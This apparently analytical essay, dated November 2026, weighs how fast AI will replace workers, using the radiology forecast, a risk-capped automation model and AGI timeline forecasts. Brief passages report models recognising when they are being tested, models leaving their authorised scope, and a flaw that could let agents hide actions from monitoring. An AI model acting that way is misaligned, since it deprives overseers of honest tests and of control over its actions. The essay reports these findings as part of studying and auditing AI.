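Even where no rule requires a human to do the work, somebody has to pay for mistakes. Suppose an AI that reads medical scans saves a hospital $20 a scan, but the hospital pays $1 million in compensation for each missed cancer. If the AI misses one more cancer per 10,000 scans than a radiologist would, the expected extra cost is $100 a scan, five times the saving. If it misses only one more per million, the expected extra cost is $1 a scan.

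Once the AI makes no more mistakes than the radiologist, liability for mistakes is no longer a reason to employ her, unless courts treat a machine's mistakes more harshly or the hospital would have to pay for mistakes that her own insurer used to cover. The hospital could insure itself against the AI's mistakes, but an insurer needs a record of past claims to set a sensible price, and a new kind of system has few. Cautious hospitals may therefore wait until less cautious ones have used the system long enough to build that record.

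Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, include this kind of caution in a model of which occupations AI could replace. They used the O\*NET database to break 923 occupations into 2,087 work activities. Four AI models gave each activity a technical score from 0 to 3 and a risk score from 1 to 5. A failure might lose the firm a client at risk level 3, lead to a lawsuit at level 4, and endanger a life or bankrupt the firm at level 5.

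The two scores together determine an automation index, which is supposed to be the chance that AI takes over the activity completely within one to three years:

| Technical score | Risk 1–2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 | Risk 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (AI can do it unaided) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 (AI needs tools, such as web search) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 (AI needs custom connections to other systems) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
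| 0 (a person has to be involved) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

However good the technology, the index can't exceed 0.3 at risk level 4, and at level 5 it is always zero.

A task gets the lowest index of any activity in it, on the grounds that a single step AI can't take over keeps a person involved in the whole task. An occupation's index is the average of its tasks' indices, weighted by importance. Suppose preparing a payment scores 1.0 and authorising it scores 0.3. The same work then scores 0.3 if the two activities count as one task, and 0.65 if they count as two equally important tasks.

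Only 41 of the 923 occupations (4.4%) have an index of 0.6 or more, and just over half are below 0.3. Data scientists score highest, at 0.71. Data entry keyers, whose work is fairly close to the clerk's, score 0.65, while dishwashers and oral surgeons score zero.

The dishwasher example reveals a weakness in the argument. Breaking a plate has no serious legal consequences, so risk can't be what protects dishwashers from replacement. The scoring instructions give complex physical work a technical score of 0, which automatically makes the index zero. Much of manual workers' protection in the model therefore comes from an assumption about what AI can do, despite the paper's title.

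Gao and Huang call the thresholds heuristic and say that researchers still need to calibrate them against insurance data. They tested a more tolerant version, which raises the cap at risk level 4 from 0.3 to 0.7 for activities with the highest technical score, and a stricter one, which lowers the cap to zero. The ranking of occupations hardly changed (the rank correlations with the original were 0.99 and 0.98), which is good evidence that the order doesn't depend on the exact thresholds. But the share of work that stays with people does depend on them, and a stable ranking isn't evidence of which thresholds are right.

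Gao and Huang also asked 31 experts to score the risk of 100 of the activities. On the 34 that the AI models disagreed about most, managers and other risk specialists rated the risk 0.35 points higher than the models did, which the researchers attribute to the experts' experience of being held responsible. On the 49 where the models all agreed, the experts rated it 0.15 points lower. Their average over all 100 activities was about 0.07 points higher than the models', so the results are weak evidence of a general human aversion to handing risky work to AI.

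The most serious problem is that the risk score measures how bad a failure would be but not how often failures happen. In the radiology example, reducing the extra errors a hundredfold made the AI worth using, but it would change nothing in the model. Waymo's driverless taxis are a clear counterexample. They already carry paying passengers, even though a driving mistake can kill someone, which would put driving at risk level 5. Gao and Huang expect their risk penalties to "collapse" if AI becomes reliable in dangerous settings, so the caps are better read as limits on today's AI than as permanent ones.

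### Do people want AI in their work?

The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* describes a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, conducted for Anthropic in November and December 2025. About three quarters thought AI was at least as good as people at research. Yet even for the tasks they considered AI best at, such as research and data analysis, nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work. For most other tasks, a majority wanted none.

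Respondents were more willing to use AI for tasks they thought it was good at, so some of the resistance may fade as AI improves. People who use AI at work every day are less worried about job losses than people who never use it (54% compared with 70%). The Decoder suggests that experience reduces the fear, but it could equally be that people who are less afraid of AI are more willing to use it.

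People may also oppose AI in their jobs for reasons that have little to do with its quality. A clerk could oppose an agent because they think it matches invoices perfectly. Across the whole survey, 64% worried that AI would take people's jobs, and only 15% trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about it.

These answers are weak evidence of what employers will do, because employers usually decide whether to use AI. Workers can slow the change by refusing to train an agent or share what they know, and unions can bargain over it. But many people who want no AI in their jobs would probably use it if the alternative were dismissal.

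Customers have more power, because they can take their money elsewhere. In some jobs, the person is part of what customers are buying. Chess programs have been far better than people for about two decades, yet audiences still follow human champions. Therapy may be similar. When Anthropic surveyed people about their greatest hopes for AI, the least popular choice was its use as a therapist and a cure for loneliness.

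In other jobs, customers want a person because they don't yet trust the machine. A bank customer may insist on speaking to someone about a missing payment because the chatbot was useless last time. That preference could disappear quickly once the software works. Customers might also accept an AI because it is cheaper. A patient who prefers a human therapist at $150 an hour might settle for an AI at $5, particularly if she couldn't afford the human. A survey that doesn't mention prices doesn't measure how many customers would switch.

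These limits do little to protect the clerk's job. The company's customers never meet her and don't care who matches the invoices. A few suppliers may prefer to deal with her, but they need the company's business.

### How firm are these limits?

Competition weakens the limits companies set for themselves. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and said the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep professional work at a fraction of the cost. This doesn't prove that OpenAI hurried its safety work, but a company that waits alone risks losing customers to competitors, which explains why Amodei asked for coordination across the industry.

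The day before California's signing, President Trump announced an accord under which leading technology companies would "self-police" their AI. The accord is voluntary, and Newsom criticised Trump for not passing comprehensive federal rules, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. States also compete for business, so a firm could move its accounts office to Nevada if California's laws became expensive. Legal limits should therefore last longest for services that have to be local, such as hospital care.

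Politicians can reverse their positions on AI rules within a year. Crowell's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) reports that the state legislature passed a similar bill, SB 7, in 2025, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In 2026 he signed SB 947, which unions sponsored and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed. The EU, by contrast, postponed its first duties for high-risk AI by 16 months.

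Many people already fear job losses to AI, so visible losses would probably push politicians towards tighter rules. Laws could then become a stronger obstacle just as the technical obstacles disappeared. But a government that feared falling behind other countries might loosen the rules instead. The events of 2026 support both expectations.

The argument for keeping people in charge should gradually weaken as AI makes fewer errors, but newer models are not always better. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. The next version, GPT-6.1, was not good enough at this to release, and GPT-6.2 is worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting obstacles.

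The tests may also be becoming a poorer guide to how AI behaves at work, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi argues that similar scores could therefore hide worse behaviour.

Even if an AI made fewer mistakes than doctors in every trial, a clinic in California could not let it replace a doctor's judgement until legislators amended AB 1979. Doctors would bring expertise to that debate and have a strong financial interest in its outcome.

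Few of these limits apply inside AI companies. An AI researcher needs no licence, there are no customers to object, and a company can use a model long before deciding whether to sell it. OpenAI was already using GPT-6.2 internally, with controls similar to those it applies to external use. Safety does limit internal use, as the September pause showed, but the company largely decides when to pause and resume.

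Outsiders can only partly see how well this works. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

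Law and public opinion could therefore keep many doctors and lawyers in work for years without much delaying an AI that replaces AI researchers. Licensing rules, for example, may well slow change in hospitals, but they are no reason to expect slow progress in AI research.

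## How have earlier forecasts of AI progress and job loss turned out?

Both sides of this debate have made forecasts with deadlines, some of which have passed. The fair way to score a forecast from either side is to compare its original wording with what had happened by the deadline, regardless of what the forecaster said later.

### Radiology ten years on

The best-known failed forecast of job loss is about radiologists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. According to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he said it could take ten years at most.

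Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on the stage objected. He distinguishes Hinton's prediction from his advice, and the two should be judged separately. Hinton predicted that AI would read scans better than people, but his advice also assumed that hospitals would then need few radiologists.

The advice was bad. The number of American radiologists rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). They earned $571,000 on average in 2025, and 7,469 positions were open in May 2026. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* puts 2025 pay lower, at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. If that comparison ignores inflation, most of the rise only kept up with prices, but the profession still doesn't appear to be dying.

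Radiologists train for five or six years after medical school. If hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2017, new radiologists would have stopped graduating in about 2022. At roughly 1,000 graduates a year, the country would now have 5,000 fewer radiologists, or about one in seven of the 2023 total, in a field that already has a shortage.

Many radiologists do use AI. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports on a survey of 215 breast specialists, published in August 2026, in which 47% had adopted AI for detecting cancer. Only 35% of these users said it reduced the number of patients they called back for more tests, whereas 59% of non-users expected it to. Similarly, 9% of users said it reduced the number of biopsies, whereas 36% of non-users expected it to.

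Antonopoulos describes better results from a network of 20 imaging centres, where 91% of radiologists have used AI. Turnaround times fell by 16% for knee MRI scans and 33% for X-rays of injuries. But in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says software for detecting abnormalities can slow radiologists down, because they have to check which of its findings are false.

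### Why did the forecast miss?

A popular explanation is that radiologists do much more than read scans. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, gives a higher figure of 66.7%, but he includes time spent on procedures. He averages two small studies, one of which appears to be the study Mousa cites. In his breakdown, radiologists spend just 0.2% of their time communicating with patients.

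If AI did all the interpretation and the number of scans stayed the same, hospitals would need 36% fewer hours of radiologists' work by Mousa's figure, and up to two thirds fewer by Langlotz's. Radiologists' other tasks would therefore have saved some jobs, but they can't explain why the number of jobs grew.

A better explanation is that AI hasn't taken over reading scans. Mousa says most products look for a single condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a day's work. A product's accuracy can also fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that wasn't in its training data.

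American regulators approved software for detecting breast cancer in 1998, after it had done well in trials, and by 2010 doctors used it for about 74% of mammograms. But a study of 43 clinics found that those with the software carried out 20% more biopsies without finding any more cancer.

Law and insurance also keep radiologists in work. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, and some malpractice insurers won't cover diagnoses that software makes alone.

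Meanwhile, the number of detailed scans, such as CT and MRI, nearly doubled in a decade, according to Langlotz. He estimates that AI could cut the hours radiologists work by 33% over five years (with a range of 14–49%), mainly by drafting reports and by clearing normal scans without a human reader. He expects the growth in scans to more than make up for this. But the number of scans would have to rise by 49% in five years to offset a 33% cut, and doubling every decade gives a rise of only 41%. On these figures, demand for radiologists could fall slightly, though he thinks the 33% is probably on the high side.

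### A company that did cut its radiologists

AI has already replaced many radiologists at iKang, a Chinese chain of health-check clinics. Gong, Li and Liu (2026) report in *AI Didn’t Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* that the company reduced its radiologists from 400 to 160 while still reading about 8 million images a year. AI first marks suspicious areas on each scan. A radiologist, usually in one of 16 regional centres, then reads the whole scan and makes the final judgement. The company mostly kept its more experienced staff.

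iKang estimates that AI halved reading time. That would explain a cut from 400 to 200 if the radiologists did nothing but read scans. The rest of the reduction presumably came from moving the work out of local branches and paying people bonuses to read more. These are the company's own figures, and nobody outside seems to have checked them.

The Mayo Clinic in the US also uses AI heavily, with more than 250 models, yet it employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025). One likely reason for the difference is demand. Most of iKang's business comes from employers who buy annual check-ups for their staff, so reading scans faster doesn't lead to many more scans. A hospital with a backlog can use the time saved immediately.

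Hinton now says he was talking only about image analysis. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that he still thinks he was right about the general direction. But even the narrower prediction had not come true by 2021, and people dispute whether it has in 2026. iKang says its AI performs about as well as its most senior radiologists, while Mousa's evidence from American hospitals suggests that AI is much less dependable.

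### Claims by AI company leaders

In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. In May 2026, eight months after the first deadline and two months after the second, Anthropic reported that AI was writing "more than 80%" of the company's code. The share across the software industry was probably lower, because few companies use AI as much as Anthropic does. Amodei was wrong about the dates, but his forecast was closer than any that expected AI to remain a minor aid to programmers.

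His May 2025 warning that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs is harder to judge. Unemployment is still far below the 10–20% he mentioned, but the forecast runs until May 2030. Even then, he could say that he had only described a risk, because he used the word "could". More recently, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he has argued that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work.

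Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and other white-collar workers within 12 to 18 months, which means by August 2027. He could turn out to be roughly right if he meant that AI would be able to do these tasks. But only about 22% of American firms were using AI at all in July 2026, so he will almost certainly be wrong if he meant that employers would have automated them by then.

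Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance and asked for a more precise definition. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a sceptical reply to the *AI 2027* scenario, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. People could disagree about what "meaningfully" means, because AI might already meet that standard if, as METR estimates, it accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

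| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton: AI does better than radiologists | 2016 | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Wrong for 2021, disputed for 2026 |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei: AI writes essentially all code | March 2025 | March 2026 | Missed |
| Amodei: AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | May 2025 | May 2030 | Open |
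| Anthropic: powerful AI | 2025 | Early 2027 | Open |
| *My AI Predictions for 2027*: no meaningful self-improvement | 2025 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Suleyman: AI automates most white-collar tasks | February 2026 | August 2027 | Open |

The technology companies' overdue claims were all too optimistic. So were most executives' promises about self-driving cars.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Professional forecasters, by contrast, have underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute now runs the expert panel whose median date for AGI is 2050. In 2026 it said that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating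 progress.

People who expect fast progress have a more mixed record. In late 2024 the website AI Digest began asking its followers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people replied. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
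|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
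| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |

They also underestimated how quickly AI would become a weapons risk, giving only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did.

Epoch AI considers the error about revenue the most striking. Part of it came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure. The true figure was about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

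The forecasts were too optimistic on only one benchmark, SWE-bench, and the benchmark itself may have been flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 82, had tests that could reject correct solutions. Even a flawless programmer might therefore have scored only about 84%, below the forecast of 88%.

Respondents who expected machines to outperform people by 2030 were about as accurate overall as those who expected it later. We can therefore learn little from next year's test scores about which group is right, since people who agree about the scores can still disagree about what they mean for work.

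### How did *AI 2027* do in its first year?

Before *AI 2027*, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was known for a 2021 blog post that predicted the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the post's accuracy but lists some errors. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports in 2024, but both happened in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that didn't come. The reviewer co-wrote *AI 2027*, so the review is not independent.

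AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, based on the quantitative predictions. Most of the other predictions, such as that the first agents would be impressive but unreliable, were on schedule.

The 65% combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted for the leading company. Its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%, though here too the benchmark's faults may have made the prediction unreachable.

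The grade also depends on the method. The authors averaged the results by category because seven of their 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. For time horizons, AI progressed at 1.04 times the pace of a typical scenario-matching run of their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line they had published, which contained an error.

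The scenario was published in April 2025 and reaches its climax 32 months later, at the end of 2027. At 65% of that pace, the climax would come after 49 months, in mid-2029. The authors moved the date to mid-2030 because they expected computing power to grow more slowly in future.

Their personal forecasts have moved a lot too. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By early 2026, Kokotajlo expected full automation of coding in 2029, and Lifland expected it in the early 2030s. By November, the whole group thought that even a SAR, a harder milestone, was likely in 2027.

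It is reasonable to change a forecast when the evidence changes, but it matters which evidence prompted the change. In the 2025 grading, the forecasters judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had described, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the initial speedup. Lifland and colleagues reversed that judgement in November 2026, based on METR's report. Their dates depend heavily on the size of this speedup, which is one of the hardest quantities for outsiders to measure.

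The group's model had assigned METR's figures less than a 4% chance. Good forecasters occasionally see events they thought that unlikely, but a model whose forecast can miss this badly within three months can't predict the date of a SAR to within a year or two. The new dates could move again just as quickly, in either direction.

### Are capability forecasts too slow and job forecasts too fast?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, says that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. People may also underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how soon it will take jobs. The mathematics gold medal and the hacking contests fit the first pattern, and radiology fits the second.

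There are many exceptions to the claim that AI has progressed faster than forecast. *AI 2027* expected faster progress in 2025 than occurred, and Hinton's five-year deadline for AI to read scans was too early. Planned Obsolescence, whose author took part in the AI Digest survey, reports forecasts that were somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, the reverse of the supposed pattern. Revenue doesn't measure employment, but it shows that customers found AI worth paying for sooner than even enthusiasts expected.

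Of the job-loss forecasts covered here, only the one about radiology has reached its deadline. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds an economist's example of accountants, whom people in the 1990s expected spreadsheets to wipe out. Both examples are famous because the forecasts failed. Occupations that shrank on schedule get little coverage, and few people make forecasts about ordinary occupations at all. For example, Mousa notes that machines make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram, but there is no well-known forecast about moderators to compare with these figures.

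Forecasts about capability are also easier to check, because they can specify a benchmark score and a date. Most warnings about jobs give neither a measure nor a date, or set a deadline still years away. Amodei's and Suleyman's claims will be better tests than the radiology forecast, since they cover many occupations and came from people who could see modern AI agents.

The pattern could break suddenly, even if it has held so far. Radiologists kept their jobs because AI could read only some scans, the law required a doctor, and doctors wanted more scans. The accounts clerk has no licence to protect her, and her employer won't receive more invoices because it can process them faster. If AI learns to handle the awkward invoices, her office will resemble iKang more than the Mayo Clinic.

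## How can a reader judge a forecast about AI workers?

In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that a SAR, an AI that replaces researchers at an AI company, would probably arrive in 2027. An accounts clerk can't tell from this forecast whether to retrain, because she would lose her job to AI only if it could also do accounts and her employer decided to use it.

Even the SAR milestone is hard to observe. It depends on whether a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones. No company is likely to face that choice, so people could argue for months about whether a SAR exists. The *State of AI Report*, which an investor publishes, predicts that in 2026–2027 an autonomous AI team will set its own agenda and beat human-led research on AI models, given equal time and computing power. That prediction would be easier to check, because a company could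 run the contest and publish the result.

### Conditions, dates and evidence

Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. Suppose a SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. The overall chance is then 45%, slightly less than even. If companies paused for a year, the assumption would fail and the forecast would go untested. If they paused for 11 days, as OpenAI did, people would disagree about whether the slowdown was substantial, unless the forecasters had defined "substantial" in advance.

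It also matters whether a date is a median or a most likely year, because the two can easily differ. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set their scenario in the year they considered most likely. In November 2025 they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that their medians were somewhat later. If AGI had, for example, a 15% chance of arriving in each year from 2027, provided it hadn't arrived already, 2027 would be the most likely year, but the median would be 2031.

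A reader can also check what the evidence measures. *Lab vs. Life* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's example of GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. That score is weak evidence of whether it could practise law, because the exam tests memorised knowledge more than the skills lawyers use at work.

The METR estimate behind the 2027 forecast is also about test scores. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the combined score of Anthropic's models has risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports METR's caveat that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the change.

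Even if the figure is right, three more things have to happen before AI affects the clerk's job. Faster gains in scores have to lead to AI systems that are much better at research, their skills have to carry over to accounting, and employers have to adopt them. If each step has a 70% chance, assuming the previous ones have happened, the chance of all three is about 34%.

Finally, a reader can ask what would prove the forecast wrong. A single missed date can't refute a 60% forecast, because events with a 60% chance fail to happen four times in ten. But forecasters can name signs that should appear earlier. Newman listed such signs in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* at the start of 2025. He said that if AGI were only a few years away, many of them should show major progress in 2025 and nearly all of them in 2026. His signs included at least one breakthrough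 a year as important as the first reasoning models. People can argue about what counts as a breakthrough, but a reader can check his list on a known date.

### Capability by 2035 and replacement by 2035

A forecast about jobs is much clearer when it gives separate chances for when AI will be able to do the work and how long deployment will then take. In this made-up example, someone thinks AI will be able to do the clerk's whole job in 2028 (30%), 2031 (30%) or 2040 (40%). They think it will then take 2 years (30%), 7 years (40%) or 15 years (30%) before AI does most such work. If this lag doesn't depend on when the capability arrives, we can multiply the chances. Each cell gives the year of replacement and the chance of that combination.

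| Capability arrives | Lag of 2 years | Lag of 7 years | Lag of 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2030 (9%) | 2035 (12%) | 2043 (9%) |
| 2031 | 2033 (9%) | 2038 (12%) | 2046 (9%) |
| 2040 | 2042 (12%) | 2047 (16%) | 2055 (12%) |

The capability has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. Three of the nine combinations lead to replacement by then:

9% + 12% + 9% = 30%

So this person can expect both capable AI by 2035 and most clerks to still have jobs then, without contradiction. If the lags were 1, 3 and 7 years with the same chances, a capability that arrived in 2028 would always lead to replacement by 2035, and one that arrived in 2031 would do so 70% of the time. The chance of replacement by 2035 would then be 30% + 21% = 51%. Shorter lags could raise it to at most 60%, which is the chance that capable AI arrives by 2035.

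The result is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. One combination of capability date and lag gives exactly 2035, so if the middle lag were eight years instead of seven, the chance of replacement by 2035 would fall from 30% to 18%. A reader also can't find the median replacement date by adding the median lag to the median capability date. Here that sum is 2031 plus seven years, or 2038, but the chance of replacement by then is only 42%, and the median replacement date is 2042.

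Two forecasters can give the same chance of replacement by 2035 for opposite reasons. A second forecaster who gives the capability a 30% chance of arriving in 2028 and a 70% chance of arriving in 2040, and who expects the short lags, also gets 30%. If AI could do the clerk's job in 2028, the second forecaster would become certain of replacement by 2035, while the first, who is less sure of the short lags, would raise their estimate only to 70%. A reader who asks when a forecaster expects the capability and how long they expect deployment to take can therefore see what evidence would change the forecaster's mind.

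### What if better AI shortens the lag?

The multiplication assumes that an early arrival tells us nothing about the lag. That is probably wrong, but it isn't obvious in which direction.

If the capability arrives in 2028, AI has probably been speeding up its own development, and it may keep improving fast enough to help firms adopt it. Suppose the lag after a 2028 arrival therefore has a 60% chance of being 2 years, a 30% chance of being 7 years and a 10% chance of being 15 years. The chance of replacement by 2030 then rises from 9% to 18%, and the chance by 2035 rises from 30% to 36%.

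On the other hand, most firms would be unprepared for AI that arrived in 2028, whereas by 2040 offices would have many years' experience with weaker agents. If we swap the chances of the shortest and longest lags after a 2028 arrival, the chance of replacement by 2035 falls to 21%, and by 2030 to 3%. So how the lag depends on the arrival date can matter about as much as the lags themselves, especially for early replacement.

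*My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026) forecasts capability and deployment separately. Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*. This forecast, from June 2026, led his readers to offer bets on graduate unemployment. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates the "diffusion gap" between AGI and the time when AI does half of all knowledge work, with a 25% chance that it is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten.

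If the two were independent, his figures would imply at least a 6% chance (25% × 25%) that AI does half of knowledge work by the end of 2030, and at least a 19% chance by the end of 2037. These are minimums because he doesn't give chances for the years in between.

Alexander starts from the personal computer, which he says took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has spread faster so far, so he halves this gap to ten years, partly to choose a number that "won't make the smart experts shout at me too hard". Nearly all his probability of a longer gap comes from regulation. But he thinks the gap also depends on AI's abilities, since AGI could do much of the integration work itself.

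He also expects AI that surpasses the top human geniuses in most fields to arrive a median of four years after AGI. That is shorter than his median diffusion gap, so in most of his scenarios superhuman AI arrives while firms are still adopting AGI. If superhuman AI always arrived after four years and immediately removed every remaining obstacle, no lag could exceed four years. In the example above, replacement by 2035 would then have the same 60% probability as capability by 2035. Someone who thinks laws and reluctant customers would remain obstacles after superhuman AI arrives has reason to stay closer to 30%.

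The forecast also illustrates the other checks. In his most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031 and AI has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s, but his median date for AGI is 2034. All his dates assume no international pause on AI research, yet he gives a 40% chance that the US and China will agree on a well-designed pause before AI becomes too powerful for people to stop. The pause could come after AGI, so we can't simply subtract 40% from his other figures. But quoting his 2034 median without the condition may make AGI sound closer than he expects.

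### Whom should a reader believe?

People inside AI companies see unreleased models, but they may also own shares in their company. Their interests can conflict. When Anthropic lets METR report that its progress has doubled, the news may attract investors before a share sale, but it also gives governments a reason to regulate the company. A reader can give more weight to insiders' claims that outsiders can check later, and to those that would hurt the speaker's interests, instead of discounting all of them equally.

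A track record is worth more when the predictions were difficult. By his own count in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus got 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 right, but many people would have agreed with some of them beforehand. He admits that his next prediction, that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027, will no longer surprise many people. The *State of AI Report* gave its own predictions for one year only 5 out of 10, though a reader quoted in *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* thought it could have claimed 7 or 8. Its forecasts may well be more useful than Marcus's, since a lower score on bold predictions can be more informative. To find out, we would need to compare each prediction with what other people expected at the time.

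The subject of a forecaster's earlier forecasts also matters. According to Astral Codex Ten, Eli Lifland ranks first on a forecasting platform run by the research organisation RAND. That is good evidence of general forecasting skill, but nobody has a record of correctly predicting when AI agents would automate a profession.

New evidence should sometimes outweigh a long record, but recent opinion is unstable. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) said in August that the group's dates had barely changed and that better modelling had made the group somewhat more confident. Three months later, the group changed its dates substantially. Forecasters should revise their dates when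 they learn something new, but readers can use the size of past revisions to judge how far to trust the current date.

Forecasts that rely on the same evidence don't confirm one another. Zvi presents the new forecasts by the AI Futures Project and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as reactions to METR's report on Anthropic. Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's timelines.

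Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that Anthropic's progress has doubled. She thinks METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, a report of a doubling should raise her estimate to 63%. If she mistakenly counts three forecasts that relied on this report as three independent reports, her estimate will rise to 96%.

Their judgement is still useful, because people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Zvi, for example, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He also thinks many people who shortened their timelines should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying much the same thing.

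### What can redacted evidence support?

According to 凤凰网, the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report includes the support for one of the report's most important conclusions, that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

Readers are left with the judgement of qualified people who saw the data. That deserves much more weight than a company's own statement, particularly as METR disclosed disagreements within its team. But outsiders can't check the missing analysis for mistakes. If this makes the reader above think METR would wrongly report a doubling 40% of the time instead of 20%, the report should raise her estimate from 30% to 46% rather than 63%. It could reasonably persuade her that progress has sped up, but not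 that a SAR will arrive in a particular year.

Auditors can make redacted work more useful by marking which conclusions depend on nonpublic evidence. METR tried to mark every such conclusion in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an earlier review of Anthropic's risk report. The nonpublic evidence included five passages missing from the public version. A second group with the same access would help even more, because it could make its own estimate without publishing the data.

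### What should we watch?

The thresholds in this table are judgement calls. Writing them down in advance makes it harder for either side to move them later.

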